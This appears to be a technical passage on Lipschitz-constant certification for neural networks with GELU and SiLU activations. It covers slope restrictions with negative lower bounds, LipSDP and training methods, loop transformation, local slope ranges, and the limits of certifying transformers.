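The right-hand side is smallest at λ ≈ 0.898, where ρ ≈ 1.274 and the Lipschitz bound is √ρ ≈ 1.129. For ReLU the bound was 1. Both bounds are exact, and the proof for GELU is, with rounded coefficients,

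1.274(Δv)² − (Δw)² = 1.795(Δw + 0.129Δv)(1.129Δv − Δw) + 0.795(1.129Δv − Δw)².

The increase can be larger when a layer has several neurons, because one neuron can have slope 1.129 while another has slope −0.129. The table compares three small networks that appeared earlier with ReLU activations. The 60-degree network has two inputs and weight vectors that meet at 60 degrees.

| Network | | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
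|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, φ(x) | true constant | 1 | 1.129 | 1.100 |
| | LipSDP bound | 1 | 1.129 | 1.100 |
| φ(x) + φ(−x) | true constant | 1 | 1.258 | 1.200 |
| | LipSDP bound | 1 | 1.258 | 1.200 |
| 60-degree network | true constant | 1 | 1.199 | 1.153 |
| | LipSDP bound | 1.061 | 1.250 | 1.206 |

Most of the rise in the bounds therefore occurs because the GELU and SiLU networks are steeper than their ReLU counterparts. On the 60-degree network, LipSDP's bound is slightly closer to the true value for GELU, with a gap of 4 per cent compared with 6 per cent for ReLU.

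Depth multiplies the effect. In the product-of-norms bound, which Luo and colleagues state with a constant for each activation, GELU adds a factor of 1.129 over ReLU for each hidden layer and SiLU a factor of 1.100:

| Hidden layers | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.129 | 1.100 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 18.4 | 9.8 |

A chain of single neurons with unit weights attains these factors if the biases put every neuron at its steepest point for the same input. With GELU and suitable biases b, a chain of twelve blocks of the form φ(x) + φ(−x) + b has a larger Lipschitz constant, 1.258¹² ≈ 15.7. With ReLU the constant is 1.

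Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, reduce the effect. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus that of its nonlinear part. If the weight norms in that part are 1, the bound is 2.129 for GELU and 2 for ReLU. GELU's bound is therefore 6 per cent larger per block and 2.1 times as large over 12 blocks.

### What breaks when the lower slope is negative

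The LipSDP paper defines slope restriction with 0 ≤ α < β, so its theorems do not formally apply to GELU. The assumption α ≥ 0 is unnecessary, because (s − α)(β − s) ≥ 0 holds for every slope s between α and β, whatever their signs, and the S-procedure works as before. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* states the incremental constraint for any real α and β.

Some shortcuts that build on the assumption do fail:

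- Interval propagation can no longer evaluate the activation only at the ends of an interval. On [−3, 0], GELU is −0.004 at one end and 0 at the other, but its minimum in between is −0.170.
- The cheaper inequality for pairs of neurons, (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 4Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0, is false. If both inputs change by the same small amount t, one neuron near √2 and the other near −√2, the left-hand side is about −0.58t².
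- The constraints that rely on sorting the neurons by output need both w and v − w to be nondecreasing in v. For GELU neither is. The quantities w − αv and βv − w are, and can take their place.

The layer-by-layer method of Xu and Sivaranjani is an example of how easy it is to make the assumption wrongly. They guarantee that its semidefinite programs have a solution if α and β never have opposite signs, and they say that all commonly used activations meet this condition. SiLU does not, although they list it among the activations that their previous method could not handle.

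Xu and Sivaranjani's guarantee can be extended to negative αβ, because sufficiently small multipliers still satisfy each layer's program. For one GELU neuron, the program gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 1.129. The fastest variant does not extend to negative αβ, because it needs slope ranges with one end at zero, and widening a range that has zero in its interior cannot produce one. Xu and Sivaranjani also use this variant as a fallback when a solver fails, so GELU networks cannot use this fallback unless every neuron's local slope range avoids a change of sign.

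### Training with the lower slope set to zero

Methods that enforce a Lipschitz bound during training often set α = 0. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, point out that this rules out non-monotone activations.

The [0, 1] convention is harmless for leaky ReLU, because widening [0.1, 1] to [0, 1] gives a valid but looser constraint. For GELU it narrows the range, and the resulting certificate can be false. Dividing GELU by its largest slope does not fix this. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses GELU/1.1289, which has Lipschitz constant 1. That is enough for a product-of-norms bound, but the slopes lie in [−0.114, 1]. With this activation, the network φ(x) + φ(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1.114, while LipSDP with slopes [0, 1] would certify 1.

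That paper also divides by 1.1289 a second time in its bound for a block of two weight matrices with GELU/1.1289 between them. With unit weights, the printed formula gives 0.886, but the block's Lipschitz constant is 1.

The attraction of α = 0 is that the term −2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ disappears from the Lipschitz inequality, where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. For fixed T, the condition then becomes linear in the weights. A negative αβ does not spoil this. For GELU the term is +0.291·W₀ᵀTW₀, and one extra block takes care of it:

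```
[ -ρI     W₀ᵀT    κW₀ᵀT     0   ]
[ TW₀     -2T       0      W₁ᵀ  ]
[ κTW₀     0       -T       0   ]
[  0       W₁       0      -I   ]
```

Here κ = √(−2αβ), which is about 0.540 for GELU and 0.469 for SiLU. The network satisfies the Lipschitz bound √ρ if this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, but searching for T at the same time is still nonconvex, as in the earlier training methods.

### Recentring the slopes

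Loop transformation, a standard tool of control theory, removes the dependence on the signs of α and β. ul Abdeen and colleagues use it to treat weights and multipliers together. It applies to slopes the middle-slope form that Junnarkar and colleagues used for sectors:

φ(v) = mv + rz(v),  m = (α + β)/2,  r = (β − α)/2.

The remainder z has slopes in [−1, 1], and its incremental constraint is

(Δv)² − (Δz)² ≥ 0,

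with no product of Δv and Δz. For GELU and SiLU, m is exactly ½, as it is for ReLU, and r is about 0.629 and 0.600 respectively. For GELU, z is v(Φ(v) − ½)/r, a smooth counterpart of the |v| that ReLU gives.

The line mv then joins the linear part of the network. With one hidden layer and ignoring biases, this gives

v = W₀x,  f = ½W₁W₀x + rW₁z.

In a deeper network, each layer's line feeds into later layers, and combining these contributions requires one matrix inversion. The inverse always exists because signals only travel forward.

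Recentring makes some proofs very short. For example, in φ(x) + φ(−x) the linear terms x/2 and −x/2 cancel, which leaves r(z₁ + z₂). Each zᵢ changes by at most |Δx|, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most 2r, which is 1.258 for GELU. The bound for a single GELU neuron is ½ + r = 1.129. Recentring only changes variables, so it cannot tighten a LipSDP bound for given weights.

Its benefit is in training. Write Q for the inverse of T. For one hidden layer, the condition for a Lipschitz bound L is that the matrix

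```
[ L²I     0     K₁ᵀ    K₃ᵀ ]
[  0      Q      0     K₄ᵀ ]
[  K₁     0      Q      0  ]
[  K₃     K₄     0      I  ]
```

has no negative eigenvalue, where K₁ = W₀, K₃ = ½W₁W₀ and K₄ = rW₁Q. The matrix is linear in L², Q and the K's, so a solver can search over all of them at once.

The overall training problem remains nonconvex, though, because K₃ and K₄ must come from the same weights as K₁. ul Abdeen and colleagues alternate between updating the weights by gradient descent, solving the semidefinite program, and penalising the mismatch, with no guarantee of reaching the global optimum. They stop once the mismatch is below a tolerance, so a strict certificate requires recomputing the bound for the final weights. They derive the slope ranges from bounds on the inputs, so a certificate that uses ranges narrower than the global ones is valid only for inputs within those bounds.

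On handwritten digits, the method of ul Abdeen and colleagues reached a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training gave a bound of 140.6 with 96.5 per cent accuracy, and the earlier method of Pauli and colleagues, which sets α = 0, gave 13.2 with 96.3 per cent. These results show that the transformation works in practice, but ul Abdeen and colleagues report no such results for GELU or SiLU. Their faster method for larger networks multiplies the norms of the weight matrices and assumes that every activation has Lipschitz constant 1, so a GELU network would need an extra factor of 1.129 per hidden layer.

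### Putting the shape back

In the pointwise certificates of Fazlyab and colleagues, three further inequalities can replace the exact ReLU conditions for GELU.

The output w = GELU(v) satisfies w ≥ −0.170. Since GELU(v) − GELU(−v) = v, it also satisfies w ≥ v − 0.170. Together with the sector constraint, these two bounds imply that GELU is never above ReLU and at most 0.170 below it.

The third replaces complementarity. For GELU,

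w(v − w) = v²Φ(v)(1 − Φ(v)),

which is never negative and never exceeds 0.148. The inequality w(v − w) ≤ 0.148 forces the output close to 0 or close to v when |v| is large. The table shows how the permitted outputs shrink as each inequality joins the sector.

| v | Sector [0, 1] | With the two linear bounds | With w(v − w) ≤ 0.148 as well | GELU(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 to 0 | −0.170 to 0 | −0.077 to 0 | −0.046 |
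| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.330 to 0.5 | 0.330 to 0.5 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1.830 to 2 | 1.923 to 2 | 1.954 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 4.830 to 5 | 4.970 to 5 | 5.000 |

For SiLU, 0.279 replaces 0.170 and 0.440 replaces 0.148. Constants must be rounded in the direction that loosens the bound. The minimum of SiLU is −0.27846, so w ≥ −0.278 is false, while the value −0.28 listed in *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) is a valid lower bound.

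These inequalities help with questions about a set of inputs, but not with a stability proof at v* = 0, where all three are strict and must have a zero multiplier. They also do not help with a Lipschitz certificate, because a function's distance from ReLU does not bound its slopes. For example, Swish with a parameter a > 0, v·σ(av), is within 0.279/a of ReLU, but *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) proves that its largest and smallest slopes are the same for every a. At a = 10 the function is within 0.028 of ReLU and still has slopes from −0.100 to 1.100.

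Lipschitz certificates improve only with local slope ranges. The slope of GELU rises between −√2 and √2 and falls elsewhere, so its extremes on an interval occur at the ends or at ±√2. With the ends rounded outward, this gives:

| Interval for v | Slope range of GELU | Slope range of ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | [−0.129, −0.011] | [0, 0] |
| [−0.75, 0.75] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 1] | [−0.084, 1.084] | [0, 1] |
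| [1, 3] | [1.011, 1.129] | [1, 1] |
| [3, 5] | [1, 1.012] | [1, 1] |

A GELU neuron whose input stays above −0.75 never has a negative slope, so it meets the original LipSDP assumption. But GELU is not exactly linear on any interval, so an analyst cannot remove always-active neurons as they can with ReLU.

Bounds on the pre-activation also give straight lines above and below the curve. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) uses the chord between the end points as the upper line when the interval contains zero, and a tangent as the lower line. For GELU on [−1, 1], the chord gives w ≤ v/2 + 0.342, which lowers the largest permitted output at v = 1 from 1 to 0.842. The output's gap below the upper line times its gap above the lower line is nonnegative, which is a quadratic constraint like that of a sector. Sampled-and-verified constraints would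 be another option, but Khalife and colleagues demonstrated them on tanh and saturation, not on GELU or SiLU.

### Certificates for GELU and SiLU networks

Few published certificates cover networks with GELU or SiLU activations. The semidefinite methods of 2025 and 2026 have mostly reported results for other activations. Xu and Sivaranjani, for example, used ReLU for their main comparison on small random networks. The literature therefore lacks numbers showing how much tighter a semidefinite bound is than the product of norms on a trained GELU network.

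GELU and SiLU are most common in transformers, where attention layers are a much larger obstacle to certification than the factor of 1.129 per layer. Attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other and have no global Lipschitz constant. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), no transformer has been certified for input changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks.

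*BlockCert* (2025) certifies local Lipschitz bounds for selected sublayers of TinyLlama, a small language model, and assumes the Lipschitz property of the whole model. The selected sublayers are feedforward, and in Llama-type models such sublayers multiply the output of a SiLU by a second linear function of the input. The product SiLU(a)·b has slope SiLU(a) with respect to b, and this slope grows without limit as a does. A slope range for SiLU alone is therefore not enough to bound the layer's Lipschitz constant, and any certificate must also limit the size of the inputs.
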